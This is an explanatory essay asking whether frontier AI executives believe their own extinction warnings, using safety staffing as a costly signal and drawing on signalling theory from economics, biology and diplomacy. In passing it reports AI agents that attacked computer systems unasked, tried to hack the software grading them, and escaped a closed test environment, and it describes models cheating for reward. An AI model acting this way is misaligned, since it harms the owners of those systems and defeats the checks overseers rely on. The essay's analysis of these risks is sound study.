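# Safety staffing as evidence of whether AI executives believe their own warnings

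## Why look at safety staff to judge what AI executives believe?

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several of their leaders have warned for years that the technology could kill enormous numbers of people, cause human extinction or permanently escape human control, but they have kept building it. Observers disagree about whether these executives believe their own warnings. One kind of evidence is safety staffing, meaning how many people a company employs to study and reduce harm from AI, and what it gives up to employ them.

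Anyone who tells the public that future AI could be vastly more powerful faces an obvious question, which Axios' *The AI twilight zone* phrases as "Then why are you racing to build it?" When the warning comes from a company spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up AI development, critics see it as either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing.

### What the executives have said

The best-known warning is that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published this one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. Its signatories included the chief executives of three frontier developers: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. OpenAI's chief scientist and chief technology officer also signed, as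 did two co-founders of xAI and Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organisers confirmed the signatures by email or personal contact, and nobody in Meta's leadership had signed.

The sentence commits its signers to very little. It contains no probability, no date, no account of how the extinction would happen and no promise about the signer's own products. Someone who put the chance at one in a thousand could sign it sincerely, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing everybody is plausibly worth a global effort. The organisers wanted to make the subject easier to raise and to let worried experts see how many others were worried. A short, vague sentence suits that purpose, but it is a poor guide to what a signer believes.

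Altman's earlier remarks are more vivid but no easier to interpret. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* quotes him telling a conference in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and that there would be "great companies" in the meantime. That may have been a joke, but his 2023 description of the bad case as "lights out for all of us" sounds more serious.

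By autumn 2026 the warnings had become much more specific. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) described how, that summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the software that was grading their work. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He concluded that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. Altman publicly agreed within hours.

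On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a memo titled *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" (AI far beyond human ability) than build it in a way that gives up human control, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). But in the same memo, they also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

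Not every industry leader gives these warnings. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, pushed back against a coordinated slowdown. For the executives who do give the warnings, the question is whether they believe them, and the answer may differ for each executive.

Amodei argues that if careful people decline to build AI, the world loses the benefits or authoritarian states get the technology first, whereas a careful company near the front of the field can pull its rivals towards better practice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he adds that if Anthropic ever came to think that safe AI was impossible, "we would stop". The position is coherent, since a person can think a technology very dangerous, expect others to build it regardless, and decide that the world is safer with one more cautious builder. But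 an executive who had no fear of AI could give the same argument, because it permits what the business wants to do anyway.

Some people who believe the warnings refuse to take part. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit in September 2026 and accused the frontier companies of "gambling with our lives". Hardly anyone who disbelieved the warnings would leave on those grounds, so an executive's choice to stay and build counts a little against their sincerity. It can't settle the matter, so people look for other evidence.

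### What safety staff do

Safety staff are employees whose main job is to study, test for or reduce harm from AI. The agents that went out of control in the summer of 2026 illustrate what the job involves.

Alignment researchers try to make models pursue the goals that their developers intend. Faced with those agents, an alignment researcher would want to know what in their training made them pursue the score so hard, and how to train that out. Part of this work is studying the model's internal computations, because its answers may be misleading. Before a model goes on sale, dangerous-capability testers try to find out how much damage it could do, for example whether it can break into a well-defended network or talk an amateur through making a biological weapon. Misuse-prevention staff build the filters and monitoring meant to keep customers from getting that sort of help. Policy staff draft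 the company's rules about when a model is too risky to release, and argue with governments about what the law should require.

Capability work is the research and engineering that makes models more powerful or more useful. Amodei similarly distinguishes "risk prevention" from "capabilities advancement" and asks for advancement to slow down until prevention can catch up.

In practice, safety work and capability work overlap within shared projects. One example is reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns by trial and error and earns rewards for passing tests. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, describes it as one of the techniques behind the recent rapid progress, and also as a source of danger, because more capable models get better at winning the reward by cheating. A capability researcher who wants the model to pass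 more tests may be editing the same training code as an alignment researcher who wants to know whether it passed them without cheating. A fix that stops the cheating will probably also give customers a better product. People who count safety staff therefore have to decide whether to include the engineer who wrote that fix, and they don't all make the same choice.

### Belief, truth, action and adequacy

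People arguing publicly about the warnings tend to treat four questions as one: whether the speaker believes the warning, whether it is true, whether the company acts on it, and whether that action is enough.

Suppose a roofer warns a family that the main beam in their attic is rotten and the roof may come down. The warning could be sincere but wrong if the roofer mistook an old water stain for rot. Another roofer might believe the beam is sound and give the same warning just to get the work, yet turn out to be right. The family could find out whether the roof is safe by drilling into the beam, but they would learn almost nothing about either roofer's honesty. To judge that, they would do better to watch whether the roofer is willing to stand under the beam. Even a roofer who is honest and correct might respond inadequately, for example by propping up the beam with a broom handle.

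Critics of the AI companies differ on whether the warnings are sincere, true or self-interested. The law professor Ryan Calo, writing in Undark in 2023, said that he knew many of the people who had signed the extinction statement and thought most of them were "genuinely concerned". But he thought the risk was low and that the warning conveniently drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. He suspected that self-interest played a part even among signatories who meant what they said.

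Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants, at least for the sake of argument, that Amodei's concern is genuine. He objects that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, which makes its chief executive a poor choice to decide how fast AI may advance. Proof of Amodei's sincerity would not answer that objection. Even sympathetic writers can blur sincerity and correctness. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, end their account of the November appeals with "Maybe we should believe them", which could mean that the executives are honest or that they are correct.

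Belief also comes in degrees. The head of alignment science at Anthropic, who still works there, said in September 2026 that he put the odds of AI killing humanity within a decade at over 10%. Someone who put them at 15% would still think survival much more likely, and could reasonably save for a pension. Ordinary commercial behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of disbelief than it looks. An executive is sincere if he holds the view he has stated, including its hedges, and many of the stated views are heavily hedged.

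Executives at the same company can also hold different beliefs. *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Altman told the New York Times on 18 November 2026 that he and Brockman agreed that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea" but differed over the risks and what to do about them. Twelve days later, both men signed the memo on limiting superintelligence. Since two people who differ can sign the same text, the memo is a poor guide to how worried either of them is.

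The distance between executives and staff may be greater. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, and reported that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Several employees of frontier companies felt their executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. These accounts are anonymous, and alarmed people have more reason to contact a reporter than others do. A spokesperson for Anthropic replied that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and one for OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could delay releases.

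Safety staffing is hard to interpret because a chief executive can approve a safety team for different reasons. He may be frightened himself, his best researchers may be frightened and prepared to leave without one, or the board may have asked for it. In the second case, the team is good evidence of what the researchers believe but only weak evidence of what the chief executive believes.

### People who mean it pay for it

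The proposal to test is a piece of common sense: people who mean it pay for it. An executive can utter a warning at much the same price whether he believes it or not, while salaries and delays cost real money. (Not every expense makes a statement credible, and economists have worked out fairly exact conditions for when one does.)

People on both sides of the argument already reason this way. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, responded to the September essay by daring Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down before any law made them. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes his post, which said that failing to do so would expose the appeal as "another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season stunt. Regulatory capture here means getting the government to write rules that suit the big companies and burden their smaller rivals.

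Amodei presents Anthropic's voluntary measures as "a demonstration of our belief" in the rules he wants Congress to pass, and claims that the company has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Altman and Brockman likewise point out that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a closed test environment. Both the executives and their accusers use a company's actions to judge whether its leaders believe what they say, so it's worth finding out how good that test is.

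Safety staffing is a natural test of whether executives believe their own warnings because, unlike signing a statement, it is a recurring expense. A talented researcher who spends a year checking models for dangerous abilities isn't making them more capable, so the company also loses whatever the capability work would have brought in. Safety work can slow down other staff, too. Altman has said that monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use) "have significant costs". Outsiders can also roughly count safety staff, though published counts vary with the jobs they include.

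In his Undark essay, Calo applied a version of the same test to the companies. He argued that talk about extinction appealed to them because it demanded far less sacrifice than dealing with present harms such as bias and surveillance, which takes "a significant commitment of personnel and other resources". He noted that the stock market had recently rewarded technology companies for cutting their privacy, security and ethics staff. If staffing is the measure of seriousness, a company that assigned many highly paid people to catastrophic risk would partly answer his criticism.

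The main objection is that a company may employ a safety team for reasons that have nothing to do with catastrophe. The team may improve the product, reassure customers or help the company defend itself in court. If critics are right that the warnings are marketing, the team may also make them more convincing. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. A visible safety department would help with that whatever the chief executive privately thought.

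Some of the best evidence for the objection comes from Amodei. In his November essay, he writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice, which he calls X. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, the other companies nearly always become "much more interested in X", and customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei finds this hopeful because it means competition can push companies towards safety. But a rival that adopts X to stop losing recruits doesn't have to believe the warnings.

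## When does a cost make a statement believable?

Spending on safety is evidence of belief only if an executive who didn't believe the warnings would not have spent the money. Economists and biologists have studied when that condition holds since the 1970s, mostly using the examples of job applicants and peacocks.

### What free statements can convey

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it costs the speaker the same whether it is true or false. An executive's warning in an interview is close to cheap talk. Cheap talk can still carry information, as long as the speaker and listener want roughly the same thing.

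In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled a sender who knows something that a receiver doesn't. The sender gives a message, and the receiver responds with an action that affects them both. The receiver knows which way the sender wants to push him and allows for it. In equilibrium (when neither side would gain by changing its behaviour), the sender divides the possibilities into ranges and reveals only which range the truth falls in. Under some further assumptions, talk becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences become more alike.

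An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a chief executive privately rates the danger from AI between 0 and 100, and the public considers every number equally likely. He would like people to be 10 points more worried than he is, perhaps because worried voters would support the rules he wants. If he gives an exact figure, listeners will assume he has inflated it and discount it, and he will inflate it further to compensate, until his figures are meaningless.

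But he can still usefully say "low" or "high" if everyone understands that the dividing line is 30. People who hear "low" guess 15, the middle of the lower range, and people who hear "high" guess 65. An executive whose true figure is 30 wants people to think 40, which is 25 points from either guess, so he has no reason to prefer either word. He does better saying "low" if his true figure is below 30 and "high" if it is above. If he wanted to exaggerate by only 2 points, he could usefully divide the scale into as many as five ranges. If he wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, people could learn nothing from what he said.

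So a vague warning is to be expected from a speaker whose listeners partly distrust him, and it is weak evidence of bad faith. In the example, "low" narrows the figure to a 30-point range and "high" only to a 70-point one, so an executive who gains from alarm is more informative when he reassures people. How far to discount the AI warnings therefore depends on how much the speakers gain from raising more alarm than the facts justify. Executives and the public presumably both want to survive, but they may disagree a good deal about regulation.

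### Spence's job applicants

When a speaker's and listener's interests differ too much for talk alone to be believable, listeners look for something that costs the speaker. In *Job Market Signaling*, the economist Michael Spence (1973) used a numerical example to show how an employer could tell good applicants from bad ones without being able to observe their ability.

Some applicants would produce work worth 1 to the employer and others work worth 2, and the employer can't tell them apart until some time after hiring them. Applicants can acquire any amount of education, y, which in this example teaches them nothing the employer can use. Education costs the weaker applicants y and the stronger ones y/2, counting time and effort as well as fees.

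Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everybody else. Pay doesn't otherwise depend on education, so each applicant picks either zero or exactly y*. A weaker applicant picks zero if 1 is more than 2 − y*, which requires y* to be above 1. A stronger applicant picks y* if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1, which requires y* to be below 2.

If the employer sets the bar at 1.5, a weaker applicant would have to spend 1.5 to raise his pay by 1, so he doesn't study. A stronger applicant does, because the same raise costs him only 0.75. The employer's guess about who studies is therefore correct, and the employer pays everyone what they are worth. Economists call this outcome separating because the two kinds of applicants act differently.

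The outcome depends on the difference between the two costs. If education cost everybody y, both kinds of applicant would make the same choice, however much education the employer required. Spence therefore required that the signal cost less for people with more of the hidden quality. That difference may still not be enough if, for example, applicants could get only 1 or 3 units of education, because 1 unit would not deter the weaker applicants and 3 would cost the stronger ones too much.

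The model also has outcomes, called pooling, in which every applicant studies and the employer still can't tell who is strong. Suppose half of the applicants are strong, and the employer assumes that people below the bar are weak and people above it are an average mixture, worth 1.5. If the bar is under 0.5, everybody studies enough to reach it, because anyone who didn't would earn only 1. The same could happen with AI developers. If a developer without a safety team would look reckless, every developer will keep one, and outsiders won't be able to tell from the teams which leaders are frightened.

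The choice of bar is largely a matter of convention. Any bar between 1 and 2 sorts applicants equally well, so raising it from 1.2 to 1.8 only makes the strong applicants worse off. By the same logic, a developer with twice as many safety staff as its rival isn't twice as likely to have a sincere leader.

Spence also considered education that makes workers more productive. If the gain is large enough relative to the cost, everyone gets a lot of education, and employers may no longer be able to use it to identify able workers. Safety staff who improve the product raise the same problem.

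Spence's model fits AI executives poorly in one respect. The employer in the model eventually learns how productive his recruits are, so he corrects any wrong belief about what education shows. Outsiders rarely learn what a chief executive believed unless a lawsuit or a leak exposes his private messages, so a mistaken idea about what safety teams prove could last for decades.

Reputation is a weak substitute for cost. Spence limited his theory to people who enter the market too rarely to build a name for honesty. Chief executives speak in public often enough that reputation may give them a reason to be truthful, but listeners can't easily check their warnings. If an executive puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and no catastrophe comes, listeners still can't tell whether he believed the figure.

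### Do honest signals have to be expensive?

Many people use "costly signal" to mean that the sender proves he is serious by wasting money, which is cruder than Spence's idea. This version draws heavily on biology. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, traced its history and argued that it is wrong.

In 1975, the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that features such as the peacock's tail are reliable signs of a healthy male because they are a burden. He came to believe that all honest signals must be burdensome, even wasteful, and called this the handicap principle. In 1977 he added a different idea, that the same display burdens a weak male more than a strong one. If so, males can adjust their displays to their own condition, and a strong male's display may burden him only a little.

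Alan Grafen modeled the later idea mathematically in 1990. In his model, males know their own quality and choose how much to advertise it, while females see only the advertising. Extra advertising hurts a weak male more than a strong one, so strong males advertise more and females judge males' quality correctly. Grafen concluded that he had vindicated the handicap principle and that only costs keep advertising honest, and biologists widely accepted this.

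But Grafen's model is nearly the same as Spence's, and it doesn't require waste. As Penn and Számadó point out, the equations restrict how quickly the cost rises as advertising increases, not the total cost. The total was positive because Grafen separately assumed that the worst males bear no cost.

In *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) worked out the general case. For example, a chick may beg for more food than its parent wants to give. For the chick to beg honestly, a penalty must make the amount the parent prefers the chick's best request. The penalty must change at a particular rate around that amount, but its overall level can vary, because adding or subtracting the same sum for every option doesn't change which option is best. An honest signal can therefore carry no penalty, or even a reward, as long as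 cheating would lose the sender more than it gains.

A laboratory experiment supports the correction. Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, had 196 students in Budapest play a game in which a computer secretly labelled each sender high or low quality. Senders chose between two meaningless symbols. Receivers then decided whether to give the sender a prize, and did well only by rewarding high-quality senders and refusing the others.

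The experimenters separately varied what a high-quality sender paid for the "strong" symbol and how much extra each kind of sender had to pay to switch to it. When switching cost low-quality senders 1,500 forints and high-quality senders 200, for a prize of 1,200, senders used the honest symbol 71% of the time. When both symbols cost the same, they used it 49% of the time, no better than chance. It made no significant difference whether high-quality senders paid for the strong symbol, got it free or received money for using it. Even under the best conditions, receivers made the right decision only 58% of the time. People may need many more than the 20 rounds they played to settle into the behaviour that the theory predicts, or they may never do so.

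A safety team is therefore evidence that a chief executive believes his own warnings if an executive who didn't believe them would lose by keeping a team of that size. It is still evidence if the executive who believes them loses nothing by keeping the team, or even profits from it.

### An illustration: how many safety staff would be enough?

Some simple arithmetic shows what "a team of that size" depends on. All the figures are invented.

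Each safety employee costs the company c a year and provides a benefit of b_S to a sincere leader or b_I to an insincere one. The benefit b_I includes only private gains, such as better products, easier recruitment or legal cover, and b_S also includes the value a sincere leader places on reducing catastrophic risk. Being believed is worth V a year to either leader.

A leader who employs n safety staff and is believed gains V − n(c − b), where V is the value of being believed, c is the cost of each employee, and b is the leader's own benefit from each employee. A leader who employs none and is not believed gains zero. An insincere leader will therefore employ at most V/(c − b_I) staff to be believed, and a sincere one at most V/(c − b_S). A headcount between those two limits distinguishes them, because only the sincere leader gains from it.

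Let c be $1 million, b_S $0.8 million, b_I $0.2 million and V $200 million. Each employee costs the insincere leader a net $0.8 million and the sincere leader a net $0.2 million, so the separating range is 250 to 1,000 employees. With 300 staff, the insincere leader would spend a net $240 million to gain $200 million, while the sincere leader would spend a net $60 million for the same gain. Observers could not use a team of 200 to tell the leaders apart, because both would gain more than they spent on it.

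| Change to the base case | Lowest separating headcount | Highest separating headcount |
|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 1,000 |
| b_I rises to $0.7 million | about 667 | 1,000 |
| V rises to $2 billion | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| b_I rises to $0.8 million, equal to b_S | none | none |
| b_S rises to $1.2 million | 250 | no limit |

V, the value to a company of being believed, matters as much as the cost of the staff. The more a company gains from being believed, the more safety staff it must employ before their number is evidence that its executives believe their own warnings. A company that spends hundreds of billions of dollars could plausibly value being believed at far more than $200 million. A team that would have been convincing at a small research lab may no longer be evidence once the lab is about to sell shares or help write a law.

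The last row applies the biologists' correction to business. The sincere leader profits from every hire, but headcount still distinguishes the two leaders because the insincere one loses money.

The second row raises b_I but holds b_S constant, which is a little artificial, because safety work that improves the product presumably benefits both leaders. Adding $0.5 million to both benefits again raises the floor to about 667 and removes the ceiling. Adding $0.8 million to both lets the insincere leader recover everything he spends. He would then hire safety staff even if nobody were watching, so no headcount would prove a leader sincere, although the sincere leader would still value the work more. Much of the case for or against headcount depends on how close b_I is to c at real companies, which is a factual question.

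The arithmetic leaves out several complications. Observers can't calculate the floor because they don't know b_I or V. The first ten safety researchers are probably worth more to a company than the thousandth ten. The leader is also spending mostly other people's money, and if he bears little of the cost himself, it takes a larger team to deter him from faking. Observers' expectations matter too, as they did with Spence's employer. If observers all believe that a serious developer employs 900 safety staff, they will give a sincere leader who employs 400 no credit for them.

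### What kind of cost is a payroll?

A company pays salaries every month and can stop, whereas the illustration treats the payroll as a single payment. Scholars of war and diplomacy have closely studied how this difference matters, because governments constantly have to judge whether a threat is a bluff.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for a leader to make a threat credible. He can tie his hands, by speaking in front of an audience that will punish him later if he backs down. Or he can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which is expensive at once. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's pair differ in two respects: when the sender pays, and whether the payment depends on what he does next. Combining the two respects gives four possibilities. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research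 centre at Georgetown University known as CSET, applied the same four to AI in a 2023 report, *Decoding Intentions*:

- **Tying hands:** The sender pays later, and only if he breaks his word. A public commitment to test AI models is an example.
- **Sunk costs:** The sender pays at the outset and can't get the money back, as when he builds facilities for testing AI.
- **Instalment costs:** The sender pays in the future, whether or not anyone challenges him. CSET's examples include continuing checks on AI systems and tools that keep account of the chips in data centres.
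- **Reducible costs:** The sender pays at the outset but recovers some of the money through what he does later. CSET lists investment in more interpretable models, meaning models whose workings people can understand.

CSET defines a costly signal as one whose sender would lose something by backing down. That definition fits tied hands well, but it fits sunk costs less well, because the sender can't recover them even if he follows through.

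A safety payroll combines several kinds of cost. Salaries already paid are sunk. At the prices in the illustration, a developer that has employed 500 safety staff for five years has sunk $2.5 billion. The salaries it will pay next year are instalments, and Quek distinguishes instalments that a sender can escape from those it can't. His example of an instalment is the upkeep of an American nuclear base abroad, which is expensive both to run and to dismantle.

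A company can easily dismantle a safety team, so observers should discount the team's future cost by the chance that the company will stop paying for it. Quek suggests that when a company can escape later payments, its signal may also need "tied hands", a commitment that would hurt the company to break. This could be a public promise to keep the team, which would be embarrassing to abandon. A developer that has only announced 500 new safety jobs has spent almost nothing so far.

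Quek compares reducible costs to packing one's bags before threatening to move out, since part of the work is then already done. A leader who intends to hold back a model until it passes demanding tests will need experienced testers, and hiring them early makes the promise easier to keep. A leader with no such intention gets less for the same money. This is a reason to consider which safety staff a company hires, since a team that writes blog posts does little to prepare for a delay.

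Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with separating commitment from signalling, which scholars had often confused. People who count safety staff can make the same mistake. A large safety payroll may show that a leader has cared about catastrophe so far, without committing the leader to anything.

Quek also tested what people find convincing. In December 2017, he told 1,707 American adults that one country had threatened another with war over a piece of territory. Different groups read about different kinds of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated from 0 to 6 how likely the country was to carry out its threat. A high sunk cost raised the average rating from 3.4 to 4.3, but a low one did not raise it. High instalment costs raised it only from 4.0 to 4.35, which could be chance. Reducible costs raised the rating most, from 3.1 with no cost to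 4.0 with a low cost and 5.0 with a high one.

If people judge companies in the same way, they will find a payroll less convincing than a single large sacrifice of the same value. But the experiment measured what persuades readers of a very short story about two imaginary countries, and what persuades people can differ from what ought to persuade them. Quek found such a gap in an earlier game, where players with more resolve sank costs more often, so the signal carried information, but their opponents gave way equally often with or without it.

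The political scientist Robert Jervis drew another distinction in a 1970 book, and Spence borrowed it. In Spence's usage, a signal is an observable feature that the sender can change, such as education, and an index is one the sender can't, such as age. An index can be reliable without any cost. For example, some toads' calls reveal their size, apparently because a small toad's body can't produce a big toad's call.

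Headcount is a signal, since a company can hire people or change their job titles. A company's history is closer to an index, the category in which Spence put past records because nobody can alter them. A developer that hired safety researchers when few people were paying attention therefore has a record that a newcomer can't acquire. That record is still imperfect evidence of belief, since someone may have been building an image at the time. For example, nobody can now change Altman's 2015 remark about AI ending the world, but he made it on a conference stage and may have had his image in mind.

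### Signals of good intentions

Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, applied signalling theory to AI developers. Beneficence signalling is any way a developer conveys that its technology and development methods are likely to be good for society. Rosenstock argues that a statement of ethical principles can't convey this by itself, because its meaning depends on whether companies that make such statements reliably behave better than those that don't.

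This work raises the useful question of how hard it would be to send a signal without doing what it stands for. A list of principles is trivial to fake, but a team of several hundred specialists is harder. Rosenstock sees a bind, because a signal that is easy to send requires no real change in behaviour, while one that is hard to send may leave the sender unable to compete. Signals can also become less reliable once senders learn what observers reward. If journalists start ranking developers by how many safety researchers they employ, a company gains by giving more of its engineers that title.

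However, a developer might hire hundreds of people to stop fraud and protect children because its leaders want to do good, even if they regard talk of extinction as silly. The headcount would be an honest signal of good intentions, but it would not show whether anyone believed the warnings. The developer also does not have to intend any message. Spence observed that a student need not think of himself as signalling, and CSET notes that not all signals are intentional. A company that hires testers simply because it needs them may still reveal something about what its leaders expect.

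### When the audience is a rival

A developer that wants an industry-wide slowdown has to convince its competitors as well as the public, and competitors have more reason than most to suspect a trick. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), examines this case.

The model has two competing labs, each with an early-warning system that gives it private evidence about danger from AI. Each lab then decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. Because the labs are racing, the one that hears a warning may suspect the sender of inflating the risk.

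The paper calls one result a hysteresis trap, after the physics term for systems that lag behind the forces acting on them. Labs fear losing their place in the race, so they set the level of risk at which they would act so high that they never reach it. Even compelling warnings then fail to trigger joint action. The other result is that labs can undermine trust in shared evidence by disclosing it selectively to make a warning sound more severe. A warning is most credible when the rival is almost able to verify it independently.

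*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes two main traditions in the theory of communication: cheap talk, in which the sender may say anything, and communication with verifiable evidence, which the sender can withhold but can't lie about. Selective disclosure belongs to the second. If a lab publishes its three most frightening test results and withholds forty dull ones, its rivals would be right to discount the published results even though the lab hasn't lied.

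The model assumes two labs, evidence that starts out private, and voluntary disclosure. The AI industry has more than two frontier developers, and some of their employees talk to reporters, so evidence leaks. Leaks might weaken the trap, although a rival could suspect that a leak is selective too.

The verification result suggests that safety staff can help a lab judge its competitors' warnings, regardless of how much the staff cost. Capable testers can try to reproduce a competitor's alarming finding, so the lab doesn't have to guess at the competitor's motives. If several developers employ such testers, a sincere warning is more likely to be believed and an exaggerated one less likely, which should make a bluffing executive slightly less keen to see rivals hire them.

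Executives who believe their own warnings may still not slow down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to artificial general intelligence in which the winner takes nearly everything. Many people expect "warning shots", or limited disasters, to make developers more cautious. In the model, a warning shot may raise every lab's estimate of the possible damage, but the lab that comes second still gets almost nothing, so the pressure to deploy first remains. If a lab rates its own chances above its rival's, the warning shot makes it speed up. The race slows only if the disaster is bad enough to change the payoffs, for instance by prompting governments to impose liability.

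Amodei's argument for keeping a careful company near the front is similar. The more a leader fears the technology, the stronger his reason to build it before somebody careless does, as long as he trusts himself more than his competitors. So an executive who keeps racing after a scare may be more frightened than he was before.

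## Are the warnings marketing or a bid for favourable regulation?

Critics of AI companies have proposed three ways executives might gain from public alarm. Talk of catastrophe may make the product sound powerful (hype), draw attention away from harm that AI is already doing (distraction), or persuade governments to write rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow (regulatory capture).

People often make all three charges together, but the charges are hard to reconcile. A company that warns of doom to distract lawmakers hopes to avoid new laws, while one seeking regulatory capture needs new laws to pass. Evidence for one charge can therefore count against another.

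### Hype

Warnings of extinction may work as marketing, because a machine that could end the world sounds powerful enough to attract investors. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, made a version of this argument in 2024 in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They compared chatbots to Magic 8 Balls, the toys that answer any question with a stock phrase, and argued that enthusiasts and "doomers" rely on the same exaggeration. For example, Microsoft researchers claimed to have found "sparks" of general intelligence in OpenAI's GPT-4, and people who feared AI cited such papers as evidence of danger. If Bender and Hanna are right, warnings of extinction promote AI as a sales pitch would. Writers at *Nature* similarly argued that the image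 of an all-powerful machine encourages investment and makes nations compete to develop it. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, reposted part of their article.

The Magic 8 Ball comparison is less convincing now than when it was made. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that by October 2026 Anthropic was telling investors that its models wrote a large and growing share of its code and increasingly did its research. But a company can exaggerate a powerful product too, so the charge still needs to be tested.

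If the warnings are hype, we would expect other companies that sell AI to give them too, since the tactic is easy to copy. We would also expect executives to be most alarming in front of people with money to spend, and to warn about dangers that make their products seem impressive rather than ones that are embarrassing.

In late 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely collected statements about extinction by the heads of the biggest technology companies and found that most dismissed the danger or avoided the subject. Only Elon Musk had clearly said that AI might wipe people out. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about human-level AI. Jeff Bezos of Amazon thought the fear of an AI overlord was "overhyped". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips for training large models, said that AI was no different from a microwave oven. Huang has perhaps gained more from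 the AI boom than anyone, so he would have had a strong reason to spread fear if fear sold AI.

At least one executive with a lot to lose thought warnings like Musk's were bad for business. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to ask him to tone them down, and brought Facebook researchers along to help. Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like his would do the world harm.

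Lovely's survey is good evidence against the idea that the whole industry invented the danger. It is weaker evidence about any particular company, because companies need different things. Microsoft already had customers, and Nvidia sells to anyone who wants chips. A new laboratory had to attract donors and a few brilliant researchers, some of whom were already worried about AI. A mission centred on AI's dangers may have helped such a laboratory even if it would have hurt Microsoft.

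Altman's record fits this narrower version of the charge well. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". By November 2023, when OpenAI was famous and well funded, he said that he didn't think everyone would go extinct and that people were heading for "the best world ever". In a long essay in September 2024, the only drawback he named was disruption to jobs. Lovely attributes the change to new pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators. A cynic would say that Altman used fear while he needed money and staff, then dropped it. Altman may also have changed his mind. His public statements can't show which explanation is right, because the change would have come at about the same time under all three.

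However, Lovely and the cynic agree that extinction talk had stopped being useful to OpenAI by 2023, which makes the much louder warnings of 2026 harder to explain as hype. Washington has also become less receptive. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) describes the current AI leaders as a growing "monumental political liability" and sums up the message as a request to shut up.

The content of the recent warnings also fits poorly with the charge that they are marketing. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as the website The State of AI reported. Business customers mostly pay for software that does what they tell it to, so admitting that the company doesn't know how to control future models would be a strange way to sell to them. Some other frightening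 admissions do make the product look good. A buyer of security software, for example, might be impressed by a model that can break into a network.

The State of AI nevertheless argued that Anthropic had given up little by discussing existential risk for five years, and that doing so had helped it stand out from competitors. This is probably the strongest version of the charge, since one company can gain from warning about the risk if most of its rivals do not.

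### Distraction

In December 1953, as scientific evidence against smoking built up, executives of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. They decided to ask for more research instead of attacking the findings directly, and other industries later copied them. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) argues that AI companies have found a radically different method, in which executives talk about a much larger future harm instead of casting doubt on present harm as the cigarette makers did.

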